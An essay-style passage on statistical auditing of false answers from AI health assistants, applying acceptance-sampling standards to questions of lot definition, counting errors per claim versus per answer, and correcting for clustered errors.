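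A system with major errors in 5.8% of its answers would pass the Z1.4 plan for an AQL of 1% about 2% of the time, and the 59-answer test for a tolerable rate of 5% about 3% of the time. It would almost never pass the health scheme's plan for major falsehoods. But if the limit were only "no more than 1% false", the operator could say the system meets it by quoting the error rate per claim, which is 0.8%. A limit is therefore meaningless unless it specifies whether it applies to claims or answers.

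Newer models would quite possibly have falsehoods in under 5% of their answers to everyday questions. The published reductions don't prove this, because they compare different models on different prompts and so can't simply be multiplied together.

OpenAI's health results don't show how often a model's answers are false. GPT-6 Astra scored 64.7 out of 100 on HealthBench Professional, a test of answers to clinicians' questions, but graders award points against a list of criteria, so an answer can lose points by leaving out something useful. OpenAI adjusts the scores for length because longer answers have more chances to meet the criteria. Longer answers also have more room for falsehoods, so a longer answer could score higher before the adjustment while containing more false claims.

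### Absolute limits, human baselines and limits by subject

The simplest rule is a single absolute limit, such as major falsehoods in at most 1% of answers. The public can understand it, and it doesn't loosen when the whole industry performs badly. It also reflects what matters to patients, since a wrong dose does them the same harm whether or not other systems would have made the same mistake.

An overall rate depends heavily on what people ask. The EBU and BBC found significant problems other than sourcing in 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup and in 48% of answers about whether Donald Trump was starting a trade war. If nine users in ten ask the World Cup question and the rest ask the trade war question, the overall rate is about 13%. If half ask each, it is about 29%. The assistant is no better in the first case, so an operator could meet an absolute limit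 by attracting easier questions.

Auditors can deal with this by giving professionals the same questions to set a human baseline. If physicians gave bad answers 2% of the time and the AI system 1%, failing the system would send users to a worse source. This resembles the negligence standard that Evans and colleagues proposed, except that it compares the system with physicians instead of comparable AI systems.

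Measuring the baseline first takes a lot of work. The physicians would have to answer the same questions in writing, and the graders would have to judge both sets without knowing who wrote which. By the usual approximation for comparing two proportions, telling 1% from 2% takes about 2,500 answers from the physicians and as many from the system, with a 5% risk of finding a false difference and a 10% risk of missing a real one. Testing a system against fixed rates of 1% and 2%, with similar risks, takes 1,238 answers. The EBU and BBC study had journalists grade assistants' answers but not other journalists' articles, so the assistants' 20% can't be compared with a newsroom's rate.

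Equal error rates may not mean equal harm, either. A configuration that makes an error about a drug may repeat it to everyone who asks, while a physician with the same mistaken belief passes it on to their own patients. A physician's error rate is also the wrong comparison for the many users whose realistic alternative to the AI system is a web search or no advice at all.

Limits by subject seem the most defensible, because harm varies so much from one question to another. The PCAOB justifies accepting some uncertainty by weighing the cost of examining everything against the consequences of a wrong decision, and the same comparison gives a rough way to derive a limit. Say that checking an answer costs C and that a bad answer does harm worth H on average. If a fraction p of answers is bad, checking every answer before users see it prevents harm worth pH per answer. That is worth the cost when

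$$p>\frac{C}{H}$$

At $150 an hour, a 20-minute check costs $50. If a bad answer about sleep does $500 of harm on average, checking every answer is worth the money when more than 10% are bad. If a bad answer about insulin does $50,000 of harm on average, the threshold is 0.1%. These dollar figures are invented, and real ones would be disputed, but a hundred times more harm justifies a limit a hundred times lower, so a single limit can't suit both topics.

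The drawback of testing each subject separately is the amount of grading. Sample size hardly depends on the size of the lot, so each subject needs almost as large a sample as the whole log did. Five subjects, each with a tolerable rate of 1% and no bad answers allowed, require nearly 1,500 graded answers instead of 299. A good operator also has five chances to fail. A system with 0.1% bad answers in every subject passes each test 74% of the time but passes all five only 22% of the time. Allowing two bad answers in a sample of 630 per subject raises the chance of passing all five to about 88%, but requires a physician to spend 1,050 hours grading 3,150 answers.

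An auditor who lacks the resources for that should use fewer subjects. Two would capture most of the difference in harm. Questions about medicines, doses and emergencies would have a strict limit on falsehoods, and all other questions would have a looser one.

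## What counts as a lot of generated text

A limit on false answers applies to a defined collection of answers, and the choice of collection can change the audit's result. The choice is simple in the running case because one fixed configuration generated all 10,000 answers in one week. Operators of real services change prompts midweek, run several versions at once and serve customers who ask about different things. An auditor can divide the log of such a service in many ways, and the operator usually knows better than the auditor which division would make the results look best.

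### Lots in a factory and populations in an audit

The Department of Defense told contractors to form each lot, as far as practicable, from units of one type, grade, class, size and composition, made under essentially the same conditions and at essentially the same time. The contractor identifies the lot and keeps it intact in suitable storage. The lot for inspection may differ from the batch the factory produced or shipped.

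If a lot mixes valves from a good machine and a bad one, the sample gives an average that describes neither machine. Making the valves at the same time guards against differences with unmeasured causes, such as a worn tool or a new delivery of steel. Keeping the lot intact ensures that the buyer accepts the same lot the inspector sampled.

A language model doesn't wear out like a machine tool, so the conditions under which it generated a text matter more than the date when defining a lot. An auditor can't tell which lot an answer belongs to unless each log entry includes the question, the documents the system retrieved and the configuration that produced the answer.

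Financial auditors first decide what they want to draw a conclusion about. Their population is the set of items in the relevant account or class of transactions, such as a year's payments to suppliers, and the PCAOB expects them to check that it suits their purpose. An auditor looking for unrecorded sales, for example, samples shipping documents instead of sales records. Similarly, an auditor who samples only the health log can't find answers that are missing from it. To find those, the auditor has to sample a separate list of requests, perhaps from billing records, and look up each sampled request in the log.

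Auditors also tie their evidence to a period. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2201*, which covers audits of a company's internal controls, an auditor who wants to rely on a control for a whole year needs evidence that it worked throughout that year. An opinion on the controls at a single date can rest on a shorter period. By the same reasoning, clean results from one week in March don't support a claim about the year's health answers unless the auditor has another reason to think the rest of the year was similar.

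### Four candidate lots

| Lot | What stays the same | What varies | How someone could exploit the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| A week's logs | The dates | Subjects, customers, and the configuration if it changes midweek | The operator picks a good week, or a period long enough to dilute a bad day |
| One configuration | Model version, prompt, tools, sources and settings | Questions and dates | The operator declares a new configuration to escape a bad record, or calls a real change trivial to keep a good one |
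| One subject area | The kind of question and, roughly, the harm a falsehood could do | Configurations and users | Whoever sorts the questions moves the difficult ones elsewhere |
| One customer's deployment | The customer's instructions, documents and type of user | Subjects, and the underlying model if the provider updates it | The provider offers its best customer for audit, or pools a bad deployment with good ones |

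A week of answers is the easiest lot to define, but the answers may not all have been produced under the same conditions. Suppose a fault raises the share of bad answers from 1% to 5% for a third of the week. The week's log is 2.3% bad overall, and it passes the 200-answer plan for an AQL of 1% about two times in three. If the auditor treated the faulty stretch as a separate lot and sampled 200 answers from it, that lot would pass only about 6% of the time.

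The military standard has a useful rule for inspectors who sample during production. If they reach the rejection number before the lot is complete, the finished part of the lot fails, the contractor finds and corrects the cause, and a new lot begins. If the rejection number is six and the lot began on Monday, a physician who grades health answers daily and finds the sixth bad one on Thursday would fail every answer since Monday. The rule requires the inspector to set the lot size before sampling starts, which a health service can't do because it doesn't know how many people will ask questions. This matters little if the auditor uses a sample size that doesn't depend on the lot size.

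Subject areas have the opposite weakness. They group answers by the harm a falsehood could do, but someone has to decide whether a question about giving melatonin to a child concerns sleep or medicines. Suppose 1,000 of the week's answers are about medicines and 20 of them are bad, while the other 9,000 are in a general category and include 45 bad ones. The error rate for medicines is 2%, which is over a 1% limit. If the operator moves 200 borderline answers, 15 of them bad, into the general category, the rate for medicines falls to 0.6% and the general rate rises to 0.7%. Both categories are then under the limit, although users received the same answers.

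A single customer's deployment seems the natural lot when a provider sells one model to many businesses, each of which adds its own instructions and documents. Pooling customers can hide a serious problem. If nine customers have 1,000 answers each with 0.5% bad, and a tenth has 1,000 with 5% bad, the pooled rate is 0.95%, although more than half the bad answers went to the tenth customer's users. But auditing that customer alone takes a large sample. Even with only 1,000 answers in the lot, an auditor must check 258 and find none bad to rule out a 1% rate at a 5% risk.

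The configuration should probably set the outer boundary of a lot, because it comes closest to "essentially the same conditions". Within that boundary, the auditor can separate subjects that differ greatly in harm and state the dates and customers covered. The auditor should write these definitions, or at least fix them before anyone has seen a result. In a factory, the contractor identifies the lots, but the buyer can see the valves arrive. An AI operator that defines the lots and keeps the only log has much more freedom to choose what each lot includes.

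### The log and the system that wrote it

A sample of health answers can support a verdict on the log or on the system that wrote it. For the log, a finite archive with a fixed number of bad answers, the auditor uses the hypergeometric distribution, which describes drawing without replacement. If D of the N answers are bad, the probability of finding r bad ones in a sample of n is

$$P(r)=\frac{\binom{D}{r}\binom{N-D}{n-r}}{\binom{N}{n}}$$

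To audit the system, the auditor treats each answer as an independent event with probability p of being bad and uses the binomial distribution from the earlier calculations. This gives a Type B curve, which *Attribute Sampling Plans* distinguishes from the Type A curve for a single lot.

The numbers hardly differ when the sample is small. A sample of 299 answers has a 4.7% chance of containing no bad ones if it comes from a log with exactly 100 bad answers in 10,000, and a 5.0% chance if it comes from a system that gets 1% of answers wrong.

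But one verdict can be much more certain than the other. If physicians grade all 10,000 answers without a mistake and find 100 bad, they know that the log's error rate is exactly 1%. They can only estimate the system's rate, because another 10,000 answers to similar questions might have included 85 bad ones or 115. A 95% confidence interval for the system's rate runs from about 0.8% to 1.2%.

The distinction also affects individual questions. If a system answers a question about insulin wrongly one time in ten, and only one person asked it last week, the log for that week probably contains no wrong answer to it, but the next person to ask still has a one-in-ten chance of getting one.

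### Mood's result

In 1943 the statistician Alexander Mood proved that, in acceptance sampling from a stable process, the number of defective units in a random sample is independent of the number in the rest of the lot. An inspector who already knows the process's defect rate therefore learns nothing from the sample about the remaining units.

The proof is short. Barnett (1991), in *The Validity of Sampling Theory*, derives the result by treating the lot as a binomial draw from the process and the sample as a hypergeometric draw from the lot. Let q = 1 − p, and let r be the number of bad units in the sample and s the number in the remainder. The probability of both together is the chance that the lot contains r + s bad units, multiplied by the chance that exactly r of them fall in the sample:

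$$P(r,s)=\binom{N}{r+s}p^{r+s}q^{N-r-s}\times\frac{\binom{n}{r}\binom{N-n}{s}}{\binom{N}{r+s}}$$

(The fraction is the hypergeometric probability in a rearranged form.) The term $\binom{N}{r+s}$ cancels, which leaves

$$P(r,s)=\left[\binom{n}{r}p^rq^{n-r}\right]\times\left[\binom{N-n}{s}p^sq^{N-n-s}\right]$$

The left bracket involves only the sample and the right bracket only the remainder, so neither count affects the other.

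A good example is the plan in *Statistical Quality Control* that samples 5 pieces from each lot of 50 and accepts a lot only if none of the 5 is defective. When 4% of production is defective, the accepted and rejected lots compare as follows.

| | Accepted lots | Rejected lots |
|---|---|---|
| Average defective pieces in the sample of 5 | 0 | 1.08 |
| Average defective pieces in the other 45 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
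| Share of the whole lot defective | 3.6% | 5.8% |

The accepted lots are better only because each contains five pieces the inspector found to be good. The other 45 pieces are equally bad in both columns. If the inspector removes the defective pieces found in the samples, the rejected lots are barely worse than the accepted ones.

If the configuration behind the health log has a constant error rate of 3%, it passes the 200-answer plan in 45% of weeks. The 9,800 ungraded answers contain an average of 294 bad ones whether the week passes or fails. Correcting the bad answers found in the sample would not fix any of the others.

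Even where Mood's result holds, a sample contains a little information about its lot, because it is part of the lot. Barnett wrote his paper to correct an article in *Quality Australia* that had concluded from the result that a sample contains none. He shows that sampling reduces the variance of an estimate of the lot's defectives by n/N, which is 2% for 200 answers out of 10,000. With a known rate of 1%, an auditor would expect 100 bad answers in the log, with a standard deviation of 9.95. Grading 200 answers reduces the standard deviation to 9.85.

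The result also assumes that the inspector knows the process rate and that the rate is constant. If an operator's rate is 1% in half of its weeks and 3% in the other half, the ungraded part of a week that passes contains about 159 bad answers on average, compared with about 288 for a week that fails. The sample is useful here because it helps the auditor judge whether that week's rate was 1% or 3%.

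### One verdict on a frozen system

W. Edwards Deming, a statistician famous for his work on industrial quality, used Mood's result to argue against routine sampling. *Sampling Plan for Incoming Material Inspection at Sanden* (Puntel, 1995), a thesis written for a maker of car air-conditioning compressors, explains the rule Deming proposed instead. The buyer divides the cost of inspecting one item by the cost of letting a bad one through, then inspects every item if the average defect rate is above that ratio and none if it is below.

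The same ratio gave the rough limits for answers about sleep and insulin. Mood's result explains why the rule is all or nothing. When the rate is known and stable, a bad sample doesn't mean the ungraded answers are any worse, so it gives no reason to check answers that weren't worth checking before.

Hald (1978), in *On the Statistical Theory of Sampling Inspection by Attributes*, reaches a similar conclusion from the producer's side. If a process stays at a satisfactory rate and never produces an outlier (a lot made when something has gone wrong), the producer should accept every lot without inspection. The producer pays to sample every lot as protection against outliers. Hald adds that, in his experience, the quality of real lots usually varies more than a single fixed rate would allow.

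A frozen model that receives a steady mix of questions may be a more stable process than most factories. In that case the auditor should certify the configuration. Separate weekly verdicts add little and can mislead. Suppose a configuration gives 0.1% bad answers and passes a weekly test only if all 299 sampled answers are good. It has a 74% chance of passing each week, but a 30% chance of passing four weeks in a row. An operator who failed one of the four tests would look for a cause that doesn't exist.

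Pooling the four samples gives 1,196 answers with no extra work for the physicians. At the same tolerable rate of 1% and 5% risk, the auditor can allow six bad answers in the pooled sample, and a configuration with a true rate of 0.1% passes more than 99.9% of the time. Unlike the weekly verdicts, the pooled verdict depends on the system and its questions staying the same for four weeks.

Puntel's objection to Deming's rule applies here too. The auditor has to estimate the rate accurately before relying on it, and re-estimate it from time to time in case it has changed. The auditor still does this by sampling, but to measure the process rather than to sort good weeks from bad ones.

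### How a process ends without a new name

Deployed systems do change while their names stay the same. In March and April 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made three changes that worsened its programming assistant, Claude Code. Users complained for six weeks, as InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reported, but neither the model's weights nor the programming interface (API) that other businesses use had changed.

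On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort (how much work the model does before it answers) from high to medium, then reversed the change on 7 April. A caching change on 26 March contained a bug, which the company fixed on 10 April. On 16 April the company added an instruction to the system prompt to make answers less wordy, and removed it four days later after finding that the instruction hurt code quality.

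These dates divide the 47 days from 4 March to 20 April into five periods, and only one of them, from 10 to 16 April, was free of all three faults. Anthropic says each change affected a different slice of traffic on its own schedule, so even one day's logs could mix several configurations. An auditor who treated "Claude Opus 4.6 in April" as one lot would have averaged over most of the five periods.

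An auditor who tested the same model through the API would have found nothing wrong, because the faults were in the product built around it. Anthropic said that its own evaluations didn't reproduce the problems at first, and that early complaints were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* reports that the company had tested the lower reasoning effort beforehand and found only slightly worse results on most tasks. If operators may decide which changes are too small to end a lot, they will sometimes make honest mistakes.

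An earlier fault affected the model itself as served to customers. The software developer Simon Willison quotes Anthropic's notice that Claude Opus 4.1 gave lower-quality responses to some requests for 56.5 hours in August 2025, about a third of a week, after an upgrade to the software that runs the model. The version number stayed the same. None of these accounts measured falsehoods, and a fault that degrades code may not affect health answers. But they show that an auditor can't treat an unchanged model name as proof that the configuration is unchanged.

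A process can also end while the configuration stays the same, because people start asking different questions. For example, a system might be wrong in 5.5% of its answers about medicines and 0.5% of its other answers. If a flu outbreak raises the share of questions about medicines from 10% to 30%, the overall error rate doubles from 1.0% to 2.0%. An auditor who measured only the overall rate then has to start again. If the audit measured each subject separately, the auditor can recalculate the overall rate from the new mix of questions, provided that the new questions about medicines are no harder than the old ones.

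The facts can change too. If a regulator lowers the maximum dose of a drug, an answer that gives the old maximum becomes false. The assistants that still named Francis as pope after his death may have been repeating what was true when their makers trained them.

### The auditors' rule for unchanged programs

Financial auditors have long dealt with a similar problem in accounting software. *AS 2201* lets them test an automated control once, as a baseline, and rely on that test in later years because, according to the PCAOB, fully automated controls generally don't break down through human failure. For example, a program that compares invoices with orders doesn't make mistakes from fatigue, as a clerk might.

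The auditor may skip the yearly retest of the program only after verifying that the control hasn't changed since the baseline. The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must also be effective, and the auditor must keep testing them because they are meant to prevent unauthorised changes to the program.

The PCAOB also warns that an automated control may depend on related files, tables and data. A program that calculates interest correctly will give wrong results if somebody corrupts its table of rates. For a health assistant, the equivalent is a dosing table or a library of medical articles. An operator can freeze these and record each revision. If the system searches the live web, its sources may change on any day, and nobody can verify that they haven't. The auditor can still give a verdict on the archive, but a claim about future answers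 also requires assuming that the web will be about as reliable next month as it was last month.

*AS 2201* sets no expiry date for a baseline. The consultancy Protiviti (2022) considers three years generally appropriate, with a new baseline after any significant configuration change, and says companies typically can't use the method in high-risk areas such as revenue. Few chatbots will go three years without a significant change. Excluding high-risk areas seems worth copying, because a strict limit on false doses is of little use if the evidence behind it is two years old.

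Many operators rent their model from another company, which makes it harder to verify that nothing has changed. PCAOB rules cover the accounting equivalent, a company that relies on an outside service organisation. When significant time has passed since the service organisation was last tested, the auditor asks the company's managers whether they have identified any changes there. The need for new evidence grows with the time elapsed, the importance of the service and any errors found, and it also depends on the nature of the changes. But managers can report only the changes they know about, so a health service running on Claude Opus 4.1 in August 2025 could have answered honestly that it had changed nothing and knew of no change at its supplier.

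### A program that doesn't repeat itself

The auditors' rule relies on software handling similar cases the same way. If a program calculates the interest on one account correctly, it will do the same for the next account with the same terms. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so it can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time, even if nothing has changed.

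That rules out a baseline built on one successful demonstration, but a measured rate can still serve as one. An unchanged configuration should have the same chance of answering a given question falsely each time, even though its answers vary. If a sample of 630 answers with two bad ones supports a 1% limit today, it supports the same limit next month as long as the configuration, the questions and the facts haven't changed.

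Randomness makes it harder to check whether a language model has changed. An auditor can test ordinary software by running the same inputs again and looking for any difference, but a language model's answers normally vary somewhat. *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, a 2025 conference poster by Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, proposes a way to tell a real change from chance variation. To test an update, the auditor asks the same question k times before it and k times after it, and measures how similar the answers are. If the "before" answers resemble each other more than they resemble the "after" answers, the model may have changed. The auditor then mixes all 2k answers, splits them at random into two groups many times, and counts how often chance alone produces a gap as large as the one observed.

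The test needs no access to the model's weights, so an outside auditor could run it on 50 dangerous questions every week. It can't establish whether the answers became less true, because rewording and new falsehoods both change them. Its sensitivity is also uncertain. Rauba and colleagues tried the method on eight models, using some prompt changes that should affect the answers and some that shouldn't. With the false alarm rate held to 5%, it detected between 2% and 23% of the changes that should have mattered. They present those figures mainly as a measure of the models, several of which were small or old, because there is nothing to detect when a model ignores a meaningful change. Even so, an auditor shouldn't treat a failure to detect a change as proof that nothing has changed.

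Grading fresh samples is slower still. Telling a rate of 1% from one of 2% takes about 2,500 answers on each side, as it did in the comparison with physicians. At 20 minutes an answer, a physician would need more than 800 hours to grade the second batch alone. Using the operator's record of changes as evidence takes much less work. To count as a verified baseline in the PCAOB's sense, that record would have to cover the model's weights, the system prompt, tools, sources, sampling settings and the software that runs the model, and somebody other than the operator would have to test whether it is complete.

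## Counting errors by answer or by claim

If a system gets 1% of its claims wrong, it can pass an audit at an AQL of 1% nearly every time or fail it nearly every time, depending on whether the auditor counts claims or answers. Suppose each answer makes 20 claims, and each claim has the same independent 1% chance of being false. The share of answers with at least one falsehood is then

$$1-0.99^{20}=0.182$$

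or about 18%. To bring that share down to 1%, the operator would have to reduce false claims to about one in 2,000.

### Defectives and defects

The Department of Defense let users of its sampling tables choose the unit, which could be a single article, a pair, a length, an operation or a component of a finished product. An AI auditor could therefore use an answer, a claim or a whole conversation as the unit. Users could also count either defects or defectives, which are units with one or more defects. An inspector can report defectives as a percentage of units, or defects as a number per hundred units, which can exceed 100 because one unit can have several defects.

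Suppose someone asks whether antibiotics help with a cold. The system replies that viruses cause colds, that most colds clear up within ten days, that antibiotics shorten a cold by about two days, and that Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1938. A grader might split the answer like this:

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Viruses cause colds | True |
| Most colds clear up within ten days | True |
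| Antibiotics shorten a cold | False |
| They shorten it by about two days | False |
| Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin | True |
| He discovered it in 1938 | False |

An answer with three falsehoods is one defective with three defects. Suppose a week's sample of 200 answers contains that answer, one with two falsehoods, two with one each, and no other bad answers. The sample has four defectives and seven defects. The Z1.4 plan for an AQL of 1% allows five, and the military standard used the same sample sizes and acceptance numbers for both counts. The week therefore passes if the auditor counts defectives but fails if they count defects.

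Counting errors by claim can reverse the result again. The week's 10,000 answers contain 200,000 claims, and the tables give a sample of 800 claims with an acceptance number of 14 for a lot of that size. A log with 1% false claims passes that plan 98% of the time. The same log would almost never pass the 200-answer plan, because 18% of its answers are bad.

The choice can also change which of two real models looks better. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart from August 2025, gives both counts for four models. A slightly smaller share of o3's claims were false than of GPT-4o's (12.7% against 12.9%), but more of o3's answers contained a major error (22.0% against 20.6%). o3's answers were also longer, with an average of 7.7 correct claims against 6.8. The differences are small, and the count by answer ignores minor errors, but length probably explains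 part of the reversal.

More recently, thezvi, in *GPT 5.5*, quoted OpenAI's finding that the model's individual claims were 23% more likely to be correct. He added that GPT-5.5 makes many more claims, which raises the chance that an answer contains at least one false one. This can cancel the improvement when errors are counted by answer. For example, if the share of false claims falls from 1% to 0.77% while answers grow from 20 claims to 26, about 18% of answers contain a false claim both before and after.

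Counting errors by answer favours short answers. If 1% of claims are false, an answer with five claims has a 5% chance of containing a falsehood, and an answer with 40 has a 33% chance. An operator could improve the result by having the AI give half the information and offer to say more. Auditors should therefore report the average number of claims per answer alongside either error rate.

### How factuality measures split text

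Most current factuality measures use a language model to split a text into "atomic facts", each with one piece of information. They then check each fact and report the share that the evidence supports. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, compared three such tools on 786 facts from biographies.

FActScore checks each fact against a single Wikipedia page. In a biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty, it marked as unsupported the true statement that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*, because that information is on the film's page, not Flaherty's. SAFE first rewrites each fact to make sense on its own, for instance by replacing "the film" with its title, and then searches Google. It takes 28 minutes per response. BAFE, designed by Zhao and colleagues, checks Wikipedia first and searches Google only for facts that Wikipedia doesn't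 support. FActScore's labels matched the majority label of three human annotators on 70% of the facts, SAFE's on 84% and BAFE's on 89%.

*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) checks AI-written research papers against the original papers. GPT-5.4 extracts every concrete claim and labels it as supported, contradictory or neutral, where neutral means that the original neither mentions the claim nor conflicts with it. It also rates each contradiction as major or minor. A coding agent then re-examines only the contradictions and can clear them, which reduces false alarms but can't find errors that GPT-5.4 missed.

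The error rate depends on how a tool splits text into claims. In the answer about colds, three of six claims are false, or 50%. If the grader treats "antibiotics shorten a cold by about two days" as one claim, two of five are false, or 40%. If the grader instead merges the two claims about Fleming, three of five are false, or 60%, though the answer is bad in all three cases. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (2024) found that different splitting methods gave different FActScores for the same set of biographies.

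It would help to check the splitting for both invented and missing claims. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* recommends discarding any extracted claim that the original text doesn't support, so that errors introduced by the splitting tool don't count against the model. The completeness score in *DecMetrics* (2025) tests for omissions by estimating the probability that the extracted claims, taken together, support the original text. If the score is low, the tool may have dropped something, possibly a falsehood.

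Padding is harder to prevent because the extra claims are real. If an operator adds five safe statements, such as that colds are common in winter, to each 20-claim answer, the share of false claims falls from 1% to 0.8%, but the share of answers with a falsehood doesn't change. Padding lowers the share of false claims only if the added claims are easier to get right than the rest. When Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies, 94.5% of the facts were supported at about 100 words, compared with 90.5% at about 500. They attribute the drop to the model running out of facts it can reliably recall.

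### Falsehoods with a common cause

ISO uses the binomial distribution for counting bad items and the Poisson distribution for counting separate faults. Both distributions assume that errors are unrelated. The scope of BSI's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* states this assumption and advises inspectors to classify an item as good or bad, ignoring the number of faults, when one condition could cause several faults in it.

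Falsehoods often share a cause. In the answer about colds, the claim about two days is false only because antibiotics don't shorten colds at all. The same mistaken belief may appear in every other answer about colds, and an outdated dosing table affects every answer that draws on it. A system that reads "mcg" as milligrams instead of micrograms will misunderstand everyone who asks about their thyroid tablet dose.

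*Rethinking Hallucinations* (2026) distinguishes persistent falsehoods, which come from outdated information, flawed sources or myths in the training data, from confabulations, which are random but plausible inventions. Asking a model the same question ten times would help tell them apart, because a persistent falsehood should recur. Existing benchmarks don't measure this consistency, according to the paper, so a benchmark score doesn't show how much a model's errors will concentrate on particular questions.

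Falsehoods might also cluster because one leads to the next. Zhao and colleagues tested this by making the first sentence of GPT-4o's biographies false and letting the model continue. The facts after that sentence were about as accurate as before, 91.2% against 90.8%. So, at least in biographies, falsehoods seem more likely to cluster because they share a source than because one leads to the next.

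Random selection keeps a count of bad answers valid even when falsehoods share a cause. But an auditor who grades all 20 claims in each sampled answer is wrong to treat them as 20 independent pieces of evidence.

### The design effect

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, which measures how much clustering increases the variance of an estimate. It depends on the intraclass correlation ρ, which *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) defines as the share of total variance that lies between clusters. Here each answer is a cluster of claims. If ρ is 0, one false claim in an answer is no evidence about the others, and if ρ is 1, the claims in an answer are all true or all false.

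The formula takes one step. Let σ² be the variance of a single claim's result. The number of false claims in an answer with m claims then has variance

$$m\sigma^2+m(m-1)\rho\sigma^2$$

because each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of claims adds ρσ². With independent claims the variance would be mσ², and dividing by that gives

$$\text{design effect}=1+(m-1)\rho$$

For answers of 20 claims with ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. A sample of 200 answers contains 4,000 claims but provides only as much information as about 1,380 independent claims (4,000/2.9).

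| Correlation ρ | Design effect | 4,000 claims are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4,000 |
| 0.05 | 1.95 | 2,051 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 | 1,379 |
| 0.25 | 5.75 | 696 |
| 0.5 | 10.5 | 381 |
| 1 | 20 | 200 |

The correction can change a verdict. With a tolerable rate of 1% and a 5% risk, an auditor who assumed independence could pass the week with up to 29 false claims in 4,000. An auditor who allowed for ρ = 0.1 could pass it with up to about 20.

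*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) calls putting the reduced sample size into a binomial formula only a rough method. It prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each cluster has its own error rate and those rates follow a beta distribution. Clustering also changes the relation between the two counts. Under this model, if 1% of the claims in the health answers are false and ρ is 0.1, about 10% of the answers contain a falsehood, rather than 18%. A reader who doesn't know ρ therefore can't convert a published rate of false claims into a rate of answers that contain a falsehood.

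### How much language-model errors cluster

The value of 0.1 is an assumption. No published study seems to have measured ρ for falsehoods in ordinary health answers, but researchers have measured clustering in other evaluations.

*Who Gets Named* (2026) examined when AI systems name individual people in their answers. It used 2,400 answers, an average of 20 per prompt, and found a within-prompt correlation (ρ) of 0.258. The design effect was 5.90, so the 2,400 answers gave about as much information as 407 independent ones. An auditor may likewise gain little from asking the same question 20 times, although the study measured how often people were named, not how often statements were false.

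*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) compares standard errors that allow for clustering with naive ones that don't, using Anthropic's models. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the naive one. Squaring this gives a design effect of 9.3, so the test's 9,622 questions are worth about 1,030 independent ones. The design effect was about 3.5 on MGSM, which asks the same maths questions in several languages, and 1.2 on RACE-H, another reading test. Because the design effect varies this much, an auditor can't safely use a value of ρ estimated on another task.

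The evidence on whether errors cluster within answers is mixed. In OpenAI's 2025 chart, GPT-5's reasoning version made about 7.5 claims per answer and got 4.5% of them wrong. If those errors had been independent, nearly 30% of its answers would have contained at least one, yet only 4.8% contained a major error. Either the errors clustered or most of them were minor, and the chart doesn't show which.

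In *HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), by contrast, errors clustered slightly less than chance would predict. Of its 4,000 Arabic responses, 1,789 contained at least one error, and 22.1% of those contained more than one. A Poisson distribution with the same share of error-free responses would give about 27%. The collection exists to test error detectors and doesn't represent ordinary traffic, and one marked passage may cover several false claims.

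An auditor can estimate ρ from the graded sample instead. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, cites a usual minimum of about 50 clusters for this kind of correction, because the corrected standard errors are still too small with fewer. A sample of 200 answers is well above that, though the estimate will be rough with only a few bad answers in the sample.

For the health log, it seems simplest to follow BSI's advice and base the verdict on whole answers. The auditor can still record every false claim to assess severity and look for shared causes, without needing to know ρ.

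### What a clean sample misses

Counting whole answers doesn't help the auditor find errors concentrated on one topic. Suppose questions about thyroid tablets make up 0.5% of the week's traffic, or 50 answers, and the system gets every one wrong. A random sample of 59 answers has a 74% chance of containing none of them, and a sample of 200 has a 37% chance. If all the other answers are true, the plan that samples 200 answers with an acceptance number of 5 will pass the week 99.9% of the time. That pass is correct by the plan's standard, because only 0.5% of the week's answers are wrong, but it doesn't show that everyone who asked about thyroid tablets got a false answer.

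The auditor would need a sample of about 600 to have a 95% chance of drawing at least one of these answers. One false answer doesn't look like a pattern, and the auditor would need a sample of about 950 to have a 95% chance of drawing at least two.

Prove AI, a company that sells tools for auditing AI, gives an example from invoice processing. A reviewer samples 200 of 40,000 invoices and finds three errors, all on invoices from one supplier whose layout the system misreads. The sample's error rate is 1.5%, but the rate may be close to 100% for that supplier and close to zero for the others.

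Doubling the random sample from 200 to 400 raises the chance of finding a bad answer from 63% to 87% in the thyroid example, and from 10% to 18% for a topic with five questions a week. The company argues that a larger random sample is only slightly better at finding a cluster, whereas a targeted review finds it immediately. That is too pessimistic about the larger sample in the thyroid example, but about right for the other topic.

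### Worn tools and habitual errors

Factories have the same problem when a worn tool spoils every valve from one machine. Under the military standard, inspectors divide the lot by "some rational criterion", such as the machine, and sample each group in proportion to its size. If ten machines make equal numbers of valves, a sample of 200 then includes exactly 20 from the machine with the worn tool.

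ISO's 2020 standard for isolated lots requires proportional sampling when a lot has such parts, and it has separate tables for faults that cluster on particular items. For a lot of 10,000 items and a limiting quality of 500 faults per hundred items, the inspector samples 13 items and accepts the lot with up to 51 faults if they are unrelated, but only 41 if they cluster. The tables for clustered faults start at 50 faults per hundred items. A health log with 1% false claims has only 20 false claims per hundred answers, so the standard would make no adjustment for clustering.

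Dividing a log by topic can help an auditor find errors that are concentrated in particular topics. Suppose an auditor sorts the 10,000 answers into 200 topics of 50 answers each and grades one answer from each topic. The sample is certain to include a bad answer from any topic the system always gets wrong, while a random sample of the same size misses such a topic 37% of the time. The advantage disappears when errors are less concentrated. If the system gets one in ten answers on a topic wrong, both methods have about a 10% chance of drawing one of them.

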